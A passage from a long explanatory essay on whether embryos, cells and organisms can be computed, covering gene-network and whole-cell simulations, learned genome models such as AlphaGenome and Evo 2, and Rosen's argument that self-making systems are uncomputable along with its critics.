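Suppose that Pmar1 and HesC are on at the start and that Pmar1 stays on.

| Step | Pmar1 | HesC | Delta | *gcm* in the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row depends only on the row above it. At step 1, HesC turns off because Pmar1 was on at step 0, but Delta can't turn on yet because HesC was still on at step 0. In a cell without Pmar1, HesC stays on and Delta never turns on.

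In the full model, a step from one gene to the next takes three hours, because the laboratory had found that most genes in the early embryo take about that long to activate their targets. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review on The Node, a website for developmental biologists, reports that changing the step to four hours threw off the timing of many genes. With the three-hour step, the computed patterns for 33 genes matched the observed ones with two exceptions. When Peter and colleagues removed Delta from the model, *gcm* stayed off where it should have come on and genes for gut tissue came on there instead, as happens in real embryos without Delta.

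Peter and colleagues concluded that the process could be explained "solely in terms of genomic regulatory code". This goes too far, because they also had to supply the changing arrangement of the four regions and the timing of gene activity. The model was also tested against experiments much like those used to build the network, so the agreement mostly shows that the network is consistent and has few gaps. The model did make some new predictions that had not yet been tested, such as that two further genes would change without Delta.

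In Caltech's announcement, Davidson said that modeling the urchin's entire embryonic development was just a matter of time, effort and resources. More than a decade later, *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* still ranked his network as the most successful causal account of how a complex organism begins to develop.

### Signals between cells

Delta and Notch signalling is one way cells change what their neighbours become. The Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius showed how powerful such signals are by moving micromeres, small cells from the vegetal pole of a sea urchin embryo, to the opposite pole. The embryo grew a second gut. Peter and colleagues imitated this in a model by giving the cells at the opposite pole the maternal factors of micromeres. The surrounding cells formed three rings, with the gene activity of mesoderm (the source of muscle and some other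 tissues) and of two kinds of gut tissue. The model lists the active genes in each ring but does not simulate a gut folding or digesting food.

Cells also interact to colour an animal's skin. The ocellated lizard, *Timon lepidus*, has spots when young, and over several years they break up into a maze of green and black scales. Michel Milinkovitch of the University of Geneva and his colleagues monitored three lizards and found that each scale changes colour with a probability that depends on the scales around it. The skin therefore behaves like a cellular automaton, a grid of squares, or in this case hexagons, that change state according to a rule about their neighbours. According to Physics Today's *The ocellated lizard is a computer game come to life* (2017), a green scale surrounded by green has about a 50% chance of turning black within a month or so, while one with two or fewer green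 neighbours almost never changes.

Zakany, Smirnov and Milinkovitch (2022), in *Lizard Skin Patterns and the Ising Model*, found that a formula from the physics of magnets fits these probabilities well. If n of a scale's six neighbours are green, their fitted values give

ln(chance that a green scale turns black ÷ chance that a black scale turns green) ≈ 1.83n − 4.46.

With three green neighbours the right-hand side is about 1, so a green scale is nearly three times as likely to turn black as a black scale is to turn green. With five green neighbours it is about 100 times as likely, and with one it is about one-fourteenth as likely. Scales therefore tend to take the colour that is rarer among their neighbours, which breaks up large patches and leaves chains. After 10 to 15 steps, a computer running the rule produces patterns very similar to those of adult lizards.

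The rule works without any information about the pigment cells. Their interactions follow the kind of reaction and diffusion equations that Turing proposed for embryos in 1952. Diffusion is weak where the skin thins at the edge of a scale, so each scale becomes a single colour and can be modelled as one unit. The rule predicts only the statistics of the pattern, not which of the 2^3,000 possible patterns a given lizard with 3,000 scales will have. Zakany and colleagues acknowledge that their description reveals little about the underlying cell biology.

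### Forces in tissue

Gene activity can make cells stiffer or stickier, and forces between cells then shape the tissue. Those forces can also change gene activity. Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint* describes work by Amy Shyer and Alan Rodrigues of Rockefeller University on the skin of chick embryos. They found that follicles arise as clumps of stiffer and more fluid cells push and pull on one another, not at sites that genes and proteins have marked out in advance. The mechanics of the whole group can alter which genes its cells use.

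Computers simulate forces well, although Shyer and Rodrigues regard the role of forces in embryos as a reason to stop thinking of life as a machine. In a common type of model, each cell in a sheet is a polygon with a preferred area and perimeter, and the program moves the corners to reduce the total strain. From the cells' shapes and mechanical properties, it computes how the sheet bends or how its cells trade places. Such models can reproduce particular folds, but they depend on tensions and stiffnesses that are hard to measure inside an embryo. A modeler often has to choose values that give a realistic result, which makes the result weaker evidence that the model is right.

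Machine learning could make some of those measurements unnecessary. In principle, a neural network can learn from films of embryos how cells rearrange as a tissue folds, without equations for the forces. Like the calculation with gap genes, such a network would predict a normal process that researchers have already recorded many times. It would be risky to rely on it for a mutant whose tissue behaves in a new way.

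### The wiring of neurons

In the last step, neurons of various types at various positions connect to each other. Even in a fly, the genome is not enough to predict these connections. Linneweber et al. (2020) found that genetically identical flies behaved differently. Some walked carefully along a line while others wove about, and each fly kept its habit over time.

The difference came largely from a group of neurons in the visual system, whose wiring is more asymmetric in some flies than in others. Flies with more asymmetric wiring headed more accurately toward an object. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the link between anatomy and behaviour disappeared. When they made the wiring more asymmetric, the flies' aim improved, so the wiring was a cause of the behaviour. The asymmetry comes from developmental noise, the chance events that make two embryos with the same genes turn out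 differently, and is not inherited.

Genes can still influence the odds. Kevin Mitchell found that certain fly neurons almost always connect to the same muscles. When he mutated one gene, they sometimes failed to connect. A model of this step could predict how often a connection fails across many flies, but predicting whether it fails in one fly would require knowing the random molecular events in that embryo, and nobody can record all of them.

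### Hydra from mixed cells and two-headed worms

Hydra, small freshwater polyps related to jellyfish, are even harder to reconcile with a fixed plan. Anaïs Bailles, a biologist at a Max Planck institute in Dresden, breaks them into separate cells and presses these into balls of a few hundred cells. Each ball grows into a working animal. She told Pioneer Works that she usually mixes about 50 Hydra and that they form a single individual, sometimes with extra heads. It even worked when she combined two strains so different that biologists had once taken them for separate species.

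The body plan of a Hydra therefore doesn't need an egg with a front and a back, or any particular starting arrangement of cells. Local rules could explain this more easily than a blueprint could, especially when neighbouring cells have different genomes. Every cell in the ball has a complete Hydra genome, and cells that respond to their neighbours in similar ways might sort themselves into a body from almost any starting arrangement.

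In a 2025 talk, *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, the biologist Michael Levin described his group's experiment on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a missing head or tail. The researchers altered the pattern of voltage across the worms' cells, then cut off the heads and tails. The remaining pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again, the worms kept regrowing with two heads. Their DNA had not changed, so sequencing it would not show that they would regrow this way.

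Levin also described tadpoles with an eye on top of the head and the mouth off to one side. They became fairly normal frogs because their organs moved along new paths and stopped in the right places. Fixed movements would have left the organs in the wrong places. Levin concludes that DNA is not a program for what to make, and that groups of cells correct errors until they reach a target shape, which the voltage pattern helps store.

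Levin calls the planarian genome hardware and says that his group rewrote the stored pattern. A computer's memory can likewise hold a 0 or a 1 without any change to its circuits. If he is right, a worm also stores information about its shape outside its genome. A simulation of the worm would then require its voltages as well as its DNA sequence, along with equations for how cells maintain and respond to those voltages.

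### Growth with no shortcut

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, is willing to call the genome's contribution an algorithm, but he argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that nobody can get the result without running it. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* explains his reasoning. At each stage of growth, parts of the genome become active, and their products change which parts become active next. Some steps are possible only at one moment, after everything before them has happened. The genome therefore contains no description of the brain's wiring, which can be found only by going through the whole of growth.

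Hiesinger compares this to Rule 110, a cellular automaton consisting of a row of 0s and 1s. At each step, a digit becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise becomes 1. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the next rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. The pattern soon becomes very complicated, and Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

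The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that no method gives the outcome with much less work than going through the steps. Compound interest is reducible. Money growing at 3% a year is worth 1.03^n times as much after n years, so you can find the hundredth year's balance without calculating the earlier ones. No formula can answer every question about Rule 110's long-term behaviour, because such a formula would also determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no general method can do.

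Nobody has proved that brain development is irreducible, though it seems likely for the exact wiring. But a system can be irreducible in detail and still have shortcuts for less detailed questions. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found such shortcuts for some automata, including one capable of universal computation. Biology has similar cases. The lizard rule gives the right mix of green and black without tracking individual pigment cells, and the four gap proteins give the positions of the stripes without anyone having to simulate the DNA that responds to them. Hiesinger's view, as TechTalks presents it, is that copying a human brain means running the growth "in its finest detail". That claim is much stronger than saying that the genome alone is not enough, and the argument doesn't establish how much detail is necessary.

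Hiesinger also says that growth can turn a gigabyte of genome into far more information. Like Myers's similar claim, this is true if information is measured by a full list of the brain's connections, but not if it is measured by the shortest description of them, which only chance and experience can lengthen.

An irreducible process can still be computed by running every step. If Hiesinger is right, simulating an embryo might be extremely slow, but his argument gives no reason to think it impossible in principle. The argument also matters less for whole brain emulation, which would start from measurements of a brain that has already developed.

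Hiesinger told TechTalks that nobody had yet shown that a network produced by simulated evolution and growth could do anything that ordinary deep learning could not. His claim that there are "no shortcuts" is specifically about human-type intelligence, and a program could be very capable without that.

### Does any of this rule out a program or a simulation?

The experiments refute one idea of a genetic program, in which DNA lists the steps of development and fixes every detail of the outcome. If that were true, genetically identical flies would have identical wiring, and a tadpole with a misplaced eye would become a frog with a misplaced eye.

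The word "program" can still apply in its ordinary sense. A program can give different results on each run if its inputs change or it uses random numbers, contrary to Pioneer Works's objection that it should give the same result every time. The program that simulates the lizard gives a different pattern on each run, and every pattern looks like a lizard's. Programs can also correct errors. A thermostat's program contains a target temperature and a rule for responding to the current one, rather than a schedule for turning on the heat. Levin's tadpoles seem to work in a similar way. Whether it is useful to call the genome a program is partly a matter of taste. Mitchell and Cheney have good reasons for avoiding the word, since it suggests explicit instructions that run one after another, though Mitchell also used it when he told Pioneer Works that evolution had made a "really robust program".

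The case against simulation is even weaker, because noise, voltage and mechanical force are physical quantities that a model can include as additional variables. Sokolowski and colleagues' model already includes terms for the random arrival of molecules at a gene, the random production and breakdown of proteins, and their random movement between nuclei. A model can also predict the effects of chance in development. Petkova and colleagues correctly predicted which mutants would have a variable number of stripes.

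But each new variable makes the work harder. The gap gene model needed more than 50 parameters for four genes in a single row of nuclei, even with the cells' movements left out. Researchers spent decades disrupting sea urchin embryos to work out the urchin network, and they could not experiment on human embryos on anything like that scale. A human embryo also has far more cell types than the four regions in the urchin model, and its brain goes on developing for years after birth. These are serious obstacles to growing a simulated human brain from an egg, and adding variables to a model does not remove them.

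## Simulated cells and learned models of the genome

A single cell is the smallest thing that is clearly alive, so it is the simplest test of whether software can copy life. A bacterium takes in food, builds proteins, copies its DNA and divides, and the simplest bacteria do all this with about 500 genes. Researchers have approached this problem with two very different kinds of software. Whole-cell models calculate what the molecules in a cell do to one another. Learned models, such as AlphaGenome and Evo 2, find patterns in large datasets and mostly leave out the chemistry.

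### How a whole-cell model works

A cell runs many processes at once. Metabolism turns nutrients into energy and building materials, transcription copies genes into RNA, translation uses the RNA to make proteins, and replication copies the DNA. No single kind of mathematics suits all of these. A smooth equation works well for a sugar, which may be present in millions of molecules, but not for a single copy of a gene, which is either being transcribed or not. A whole-cell model therefore has a separate sub-model for each process, and all the sub-models share one list of how many molecules of each kind the cell contains.

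At each small time step, the program reads the list, divides scarce molecules among the processes, runs every sub-model separately and writes the new numbers back. Suppose the cell has 1,000 molecules of GTP, which supplies energy, and that in the next second translation could use 900 and transcription 600. A proportional split gives them 600 and 400. Translation then makes less protein than it could have, so a little later the cell has fewer enzymes, and metabolism produces less GTP. Programmers don't have to code this chain of consequences, because it follows from the shared list.

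### A parasite with 525 genes

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects the human urinary and genital tracts. The model has 28 sub-models, runs in one-second steps and includes every gene whose function biologists had identified. It draws on more than 900 publications and over 1,900 measured parameters, such as reaction speeds.

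Many of those measurements came from other species, because *M. genitalium* is hard to grow and study. Some were also inconsistent. For example, the published weight of the DNA in one cell was less than a third of what the chromosome should weigh.

The main test was to delete genes from the model one at a time and see whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. The results matched laboratory experiments for 79% of genes. Most genes in such a small genome are essential (382 of 525, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*), so labelling every gene essential would be right about 73% of the time. The model's agreement with experiment was still far better than chance, and the simulation also shows why each cell dies. Without certain genes, for instance, the simulated cell grows almost normally at first and then slows as it runs short of a protein it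 can no longer replace.

The model's errors were also informative. Simulated cells without the gene *lpdA* died, but real ones survived and grew slowly. Karr and colleagues searched the genome for another enzyme that could do the same job and found a likely candidate, which would need to work at only about 5% of its maximum rate to explain the slow growth. For two other genes, the simulated cells grew at the wrong speed because the model used reaction rates from distantly related organisms. The rates that corrected the error were similar to those measured in closer relatives.

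The time a simulated cell took to begin copying its DNA varied greatly, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied much less. Cells that started late had built up a larger stock of DNA's building blocks, so they copied faster and caught up. Nobody had built this explanation into the model, and Karr and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis about real cells.

### Simulating the minimal cell

The J. Craig Venter Institute in California made an even simpler organism by removing genes from a related bacterium until it had few left that it didn't need in the laboratory. One version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes and is less than half a micrometre across.

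Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built two models of the cell. One treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture, in which a molecule's position doesn't matter. The other places each large molecule in three-dimensional space, where it drifts until it meets something it reacts with. In this spatial model, the cell's outline and the positions of its 503 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, come from images of a real cell, while the other proteins and RNA are placed at random.

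Most of the reaction rates again came from related organisms, and the researchers estimated the starting amounts of small molecules largely from data on *E. coli*. They also replaced some measured values. Laboratory counts gave 227 copies of one enzyme that breaks down sugar, but the team used 775, based on *E. coli*, because the chemistry worked better with the higher number.

In the well-stirred model, simulated cells took an average of 97 minutes to double their surface area, while real cells take 105 minutes to double in number. That average excludes 33 of the 207 simulated cells, which stopped growing after running out of a molecule they needed to import glucose. When the team restored a gene that the makers of the minimal cell had removed, these cells recovered in the simulation, but nobody had yet tried this in the laboratory. In the spatial model, RNA molecules had an average half-life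 of 1.97 minutes, close to the 2 minutes measured in a related species.

The model got one result clearly wrong. A bacterium copies its DNA from a starting point, the origin, to an end point, the terminus, so the ratio of origins to termini shows how much copying is under way. Real cells had more than three origins for every terminus, but the model could never produce more than two, because its rules did not let a new round of copying begin until the last one had finished.

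Four years later, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole cell cycle in three dimensions, from a newly formed cell to two daughters. The model matched the ratio of replication origins to termini in the group's new DNA sequencing. Its average division time was within two minutes of a real cell's, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The timing is only partly a prediction, because the team used images of real cells to constrain growth and repeatedly refined the model against experiments.

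ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports two important gaps in the simulation. In real cells, several ribosomes can read the same RNA molecule at once. The simulation leaves this out, so it makes too little of some large proteins. It also uses an artificial force to help push the two copies of the chromosome apart. Biologists do not know exactly what separates them in the real cell. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* lists several candidates whose relative importance is still unclear, including proteins that pull DNA into loops and the tendency of long tangled molecules to spread out.

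| Model | Cell time simulated | Computing time per cell | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium*, 2012 | One division, about 10 hours | About 10 hours on a 128-core cluster | Genes of unknown function |
| Syn3A, 2022, well stirred | Up to 120 minutes | About 4 hours | Positions of molecules, most gene regulation |
| Syn3A, 2022, spatial | 20 minutes | 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor | Growth, DNA replication |
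| Syn3A, 2026, spatial | Full cycle of about 105 minutes | 4 to 6 days on two graphics processors | Shared reading of RNA, the real cause of chromosome separation |

These programs are close to emulations, because their growth and division arise from reactions like those in the cell. But they emulate a typical cell rather than a particular one. Nobody has measured the full contents of one living bacterium and then predicted what it would do next.

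### Models that learn from DNA

To build a whole-cell model, researchers first have to find out what each gene does. This takes a lot of work for a human cell, which has around 20,000 protein-coding genes and a far larger amount of other DNA, some of which controls when those genes are active. Learned models are an attempt to avoid this work.

AlphaGenome, a model Google DeepMind announced in 2025, predicts laboratory measurements from a DNA sequence of up to a million letters. These include how much RNA the cell makes from each part of the sequence, how accessible the DNA is and which distant parts touch. Google DeepMind trained it on such measurements from human and mouse cells. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal sequence and the altered one and compares the predictions.

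Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from DNA alone. Its training task was to predict the next letter in sequences from a huge range of species, much as a language model predicts the next word. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that makes a sequence look improbable to the model is more likely to be harmful. The usual score is

score = log P(altered sequence) − log P(original sequence),

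where P is the probability the model assigns. A strongly negative score is a warning, though it doesn't tell anyone what goes wrong or in which cells.

In June 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* argued that this approach might fail on the human genome. In bacteria, the proteins that switch genes on fit particular stretches of DNA. Human versions are much less selective, usually work in groups, and can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. They gather on stretches of DNA called enhancers, which may be millions of letters away from the genes they control. A protein motor brings enhancers and genes together by pulling the DNA into loops, which constantly change and differ even between cells of the same type. The article concludes that the genome is not an algorithm and may not suit a model that simply turns an input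 into an output.

Some of this is a problem for AlphaGenome. It cannot take account of an enhancer two million letters away, because its input does not extend that far. Different types of cell also use the same DNA differently, so it makes a separate prediction for each type in its training data. Those predictions are little help with a cell type, or a stage of development, that nobody has measured. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that she was sure AlphaGenome would be useful, but that data on the body's many cell types and how they change during development were missing. She did not know whether such models would ever capture how dynamically the genome works.

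DeepMind acknowledged much of this when it announced AlphaGenome. It listed very distant enhancers and cell-specific patterns as unsolved problems, and said that the model does not give the full picture of how genetic differences lead to complex traits or diseases. AlphaGenome does predict contacts between distant parts of the DNA, so it takes some account of the tangle. But it mostly predicts averages over many cells, so the rapid changes Bickmore describes largely disappear from its results. Those averages could be good enough for finding a harmful mutation, but not for predicting what one cell will do in the next minute.

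The biologist Adrian Woolfson, whom the article also cites, objects to these models much as Novella objected to Kurzweil. He argues that some of the necessary information is outside the genome, in a person's diet, surroundings and microbes. Still, he co-founded a company that aims to use AI to design living things.

### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

Another group of models predicts how a cell responds when someone switches a gene off or makes it more active. Laboratories can now do this to many genes and measure the RNA in each affected cell, which provides a clear test of the models. A model that has learned how genes affect one another should predict the result of an experiment that was not in its training data.

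In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared several deep networks, including some trained on data from millions of cells, with very simple rules for predicting how altering genes changes the activity of other genes. For two genes altered together, one rule just adds up the effects of altering each gene alone. If the first alteration raises the activity of some third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and the second raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts an increase of 1.5 for both together. The deep networks did no better than this rule, even though it cannot, by design, predict interactions between the two genes. For single genes whose alteration was not in their training data, the networks did not consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average response to other alterations.

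The training data may help explain this result. In the same comparison, training on large collections of ordinary cells improved the predictions only slightly, while training on other experiments that altered genes helped more. Data on undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together but rarely show which one causes the other to change.

Some researchers replied that the scoring was partly to blame. Altering one gene usually leaves most others almost unchanged, so a model can get a good average score by predicting a typical response every time. Henry Miller and colleagues at the company Shift Bioscience argued later in 2025 that deep networks do beat simple baselines on measures that better separate good predictions from uninformative ones. The Arc Institute also reported that its model State, trained on a much larger set of altered cells, beat simple baselines. But State's main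 task is somewhat different, because it predicts how a known alteration will affect a new type of cell, and its training data usually include the same alteration in other cells. The 2025 comparison is good evidence that the networks it tested had learned little about how genes interact, but it does not rule out that better data would help.

### Missing measurements, computing cost and limits in principle

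Missing measurements are the main cause of the failures. Even in the minimal cell Syn3A, biologists did not know what 94 of the genes do when the first simulations came out, as Quanta Magazine (2022) reported. A simulation can include the production of a protein whose function is unknown, but not what the protein does. Metabolism is the best-understood part of the cell, and in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019) found support for 98% of the enzymatic reactions in their map of it, yet they still counted 30 essential genes of unclear function. In a closely related minimal cell, the functions of about 15% of the proteins are still unknown, and computational methods could suggest functions for only about a quarter of those, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026).

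Long simulation times make missing measurements harder to work around. In principle, researchers could find an unknown reaction rate by trying different values until the model behaves like the cell. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, which describes a contest to recover unknown parameters in a modified *M. genitalium* model, reports that one simulation takes about a day on one processor core. Changing each of 1,900 parameters once would therefore take more than five years on one core, and parameters also affect one another.

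Larger cells take much more computing time to simulate. The 50 simulations in the 2026 study used 15,000 hours of graphics processor time, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). That is 300 hours per cell. A human cell 15 micrometres across has about 50,000 times the volume of a newly formed Syn3A. If computing time grew in proportion to volume, which is only a rough guess, simulating 105 minutes of the human cell's life would take 15 million processor hours. A data centre with 100,000 such processors could finish in about six days. This is expensive but possible for one cell, but present hardware could not do it for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. An emulation of a brain would have to leave out most of this chemistry.

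These models also do not simulate every atom. John Glass of the Venter Institute told Quanta Magazine that fully understanding the cell would mean modelling the forces and interactions of every atom or molecule. The 2026 simulation averages over the movements of atoms and still gets the timing of division about right, so at least some predictions do not need that much detail.

None of the failures so far suggests that simulating a cell is impossible in principle. The errors that researchers have traced had ordinary causes, such as a reaction rate from the wrong species, an unknown enzyme or a rule that was too strict, and several disappeared once the cause was corrected. A failure would show that a cell is beyond simulation only if all the parts were known, the rates were measured and there was enough computing power, and no one has yet met those conditions for any cell. The successes don't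 rule out a limit either, because most of them concern averages. A cell might divide every 105 minutes on average and still do something uncomputable, as some biologists believe all cells do.

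## Whether a system that makes itself can be computed

The best-known argument that cells are uncomputable starts from the undisputed fact that a cell makes its own machinery. Its enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemistry, wear out, and the cell replaces them using other enzymes that it also made. A laptop does not make its own parts, but people disagree about whether this difference limits what it can simulate.

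### A cell that makes its own enzymes

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, describe an autopoietic system as having a boundary and internal processes that maintain the whole system, including the boundary.

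Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a single cell makes itself. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The new proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry of the cell's interior is right. Transport proteins in the membrane maintain that chemistry by letting nutrients in and waste out, and metabolism made both the membrane and the transport proteins. If any one of these processes stops, the others soon fail. The processes form a closed loop only in the sense that the cell makes its own machinery, since it still needs food and energy from outside.

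Maturana and Varela illustrated autopoiesis with a computer model, which other researchers have since rebuilt. The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen studied a very similar kind of self-production and concluded that no computer could fully model it.

### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen began this work in 1958 and published its fullest version in *Life Itself* (1991). He wanted a theory of how an organism's parts depend on one another, whatever they are made of. *Closing the Loop* (2024) lists his work with autopoiesis and several other attempts to model the basic features of life.

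Rosen borrowed two kinds of cause from Aristotle. If b = f(a), the question "why b?" has two answers. One is a, the material cause, which is what gets transformed. The other is f, the efficient cause, which does the transforming. In a cell, sugar is a material cause and the enzyme that breaks it down is an efficient cause. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) explains that Rosen thought biology was special because the only answer to "why f?" in physics is that f is a law of nature, whereas an organism makes f itself.

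Rosen's simplest organism has three maps, or rules that turn one thing into another:

- Metabolism, f, turns materials in a set A into products in a set B.
- Repair, Φ, turns a product b into a fresh copy of f, so Φ(b) = f.
- Replication, β, turns f into a fresh copy of Φ, so β(f) = Φ.

"Replication" here means replacing the repair machinery, not having offspring. The problem is that something has to make β, something has to make that, and so on without end. Rosen's solution was to find β among the products that metabolism already makes.

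He did this with an evaluation map. Normally we think of Φ as acting on b, but we can also fix b and let Φ vary. Each possible repair map then gives a result:

ε_b(Φ) = Φ(b).

Suppose no two possible repair maps give the same result for this b. Then ε_b has an inverse, ε_b⁻¹, which takes f and returns the one repair map that turns b into f. This is what β does. So b, which metabolism makes, determines β.

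Arithmetic on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, gives a small example. Suppose metabolism multiplies its input by some number, and repair map number n turns a product b into the instruction "multiply by n × b". If the input is 4 and metabolism multiplies by 3, the product is 12, which is 2 on this clock. Repair has to turn 2 back into "multiply by 3", so n × 2 must equal 3. Only n = 4 works, since 4 × 2 is 8, which is 3 on the clock. The product and the metabolism together determine the repair map, without anything from outside.

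f makes b, b supplies the β that makes Φ, and Φ makes f. Rosen called this loop "closure to efficient causation" and thought it distinguishes organisms from machines.

The closure depends on an assumption about which repair maps are possible, and real cells might not satisfy it. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (Siekmann, 2017) goes further and argues that the evaluation map is unnecessary, because a modeler can choose any β that turns f into Φ and assign it to some product b. Closure is then a hypothesis about organisms to be tested with models of real biology, since Rosen's construction doesn't prove it. It has been hard to test. Mossio and colleagues report that Juan Carlos Letelier's group tried in 2006 and found an arithmetical example, but could not make the scheme work for even a simple metabolism.

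In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must generate its own catalysts, as Rosen held. His corollary, that an organism is not a mechanism and cannot have models that a computer can simulate, is controversial. A biologist can therefore accept the first claim, known as closure, without accepting the corollary. The paper also tries to clarify the conditions for closure, which many readers had misunderstood.

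### One part, one job

Rosen's conclusion that an organism is uncomputable comes from a later step in his argument, about what happens when someone takes a machine apart. It does not come from the inverted map, since the clock example needs only school arithmetic.

Rosen called a system a "mechanism" if a list of its states describes it completely. He held that we can divide any mechanism into separate parts and reassemble them into the whole. He also held that each function of a machine has its own part, a property that Mossio and colleagues call fractionability.

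Rosen's proof uses a version of the diagram in which f does two jobs, metabolism and replication. Suppose this system is a mechanism. Its two jobs must then belong to different parts, f₁ for metabolism and f₂ for replication. Something has to make each of them, so Φ also needs two parts, Φ₁ and Φ₂. But f₂ now has two jobs, making Φ₁ and making Φ₂, so it has to split as well. The splitting never ends, so no finite set of parts can make all of its own members. Rosen concluded that the closed system is not a mechanism. Because he had defined mechanisms as the systems that a Turing machine can simulate, he also concluded that an organism must have models that no Turing machine can compute.

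The weak point in the argument is the rule that each part does only one job. Ordinary software regularly breaks this rule. For example, the same routine can sort both names and prices without being split in two.

Chu and Ho argued against the same rule in 2006 using a cellular automaton, the kind of grid used to model lizard skin. When a machine runs in the left half of a large grid and the right half is blank, a certain square on the left helps do the machine's work. When the same machine runs in the right half and the left half is blank, that square still has a state but no longer does any job. The square's function depends on what is around it, so even in a machine, a list of states does not tell us which part performs which function. So Rosen had shown at most that organisms lack a property that machines also lack.

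This removes Rosen's proof but does not prove that living systems can be computed, as Chu and Ho acknowledge. In a second paper, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they wrote that nobody had yet built a convincing living system in software, and nobody had a hard argument that it couldn't be done.

A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, rejected their criticism. He pointed out that Rosen had called artificial life uncomputable, not impossible, so a living thing made by chemists in a laboratory would not contradict the theory. This correction is fair, but it doesn't help answer whether life can be simulated. Louie and his co-authors also gave a different reason why the loop should be uncomputable. They said it is impredicative, meaning it defines something by referring to a collection that already includes it. "The tallest person in the room" is an everyday example, because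 it picks someone out by comparison with a group that includes them.

Mossio and colleagues answered that Rosen's loop is circular but not impredicative, and that even impredicative systems can be computable. They gave the example of System F, a logical system that has influenced the design of programming languages. Two other defenders of Rosen, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, had also linked impredicativity to uncomputability, but by 2008 they acknowledged that the two are not necessarily connected.

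### Three programs in a ring

Mossio and colleagues also gave a direct reply, by writing Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus. Alonzo Church invented this notation for functions in the 1930s, and it can express everything that a Turing machine can compute. It suits Rosen's problem because the same expression can be a function, an input or an output. Writing fA for "f applied to A", the loop becomes three equations:

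fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ.

Substituting the first and third into the second leaves only f and A:

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

The equation has f on both sides, but it can still have a solution, just as x = 1 + x/2 has the solution 2. The lambda calculus has a standard tool for such equations, an expression called Y. For any expression M, YM = M(YM), so M leaves YM unchanged. Let G be the function that takes x and returns ((xA)x)(xA). The equation is then f = Gf, and f = YG solves it. B and Φ follow from the other two equations.

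This solution is rather empty, because working out f from its definition requires working out f first, so the calculation runs forever without producing anything. Mossio and colleagues present it only as proof that computable solutions exist, and note that it need not resemble any metabolism.

Programmers have long written rings of programs in which the first prints the text of the second, the second prints the third and the third prints the first. Each program stops once it has printed the next, but the ring can continue indefinitely. The difference matters because Rosen required a computation to stop after finitely many steps. Mossio and colleagues suggest that his proof might be correct if "computable" covers only calculations that always stop, but that this would exclude much of what computers do, such as running an operating system, which is supposed to keep going.

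So the circularity itself is computable. Rosen could still reply that these programs are simulations of an organism, not models of it, because in his sense a model needs efficient causes of its own that match the organism's. As Mossio and colleagues explain, a Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its reading head, and no program makes the head that reads it. A simulation represents an enzyme as data for the reading head to work on, so an efficient cause in the cell becomes a material cause in the computer. Mossio and colleagues accept that life is "definitely not computable" if computing it requires such a model.

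That result shows only that computers do not build themselves, which was never in doubt. It doesn't imply that a simulation would get anything wrong about a cell's behaviour. The whole-cell models already described contain part of the loop, since their simulated enzymes help make the materials for more simulated enzymes.

Mossio and colleagues claim only that closure is not what would make life uncomputable. They reject the physical Church–Turing thesis and suspect that a full theory of life might be uncomputable because of the way matter behaves inside a cell. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, raises a different difficulty for people who rely on Rosen. Rosen's argument treats organisms as if time and material made no difference, but enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, think both are essential.

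### Machines that copy themselves

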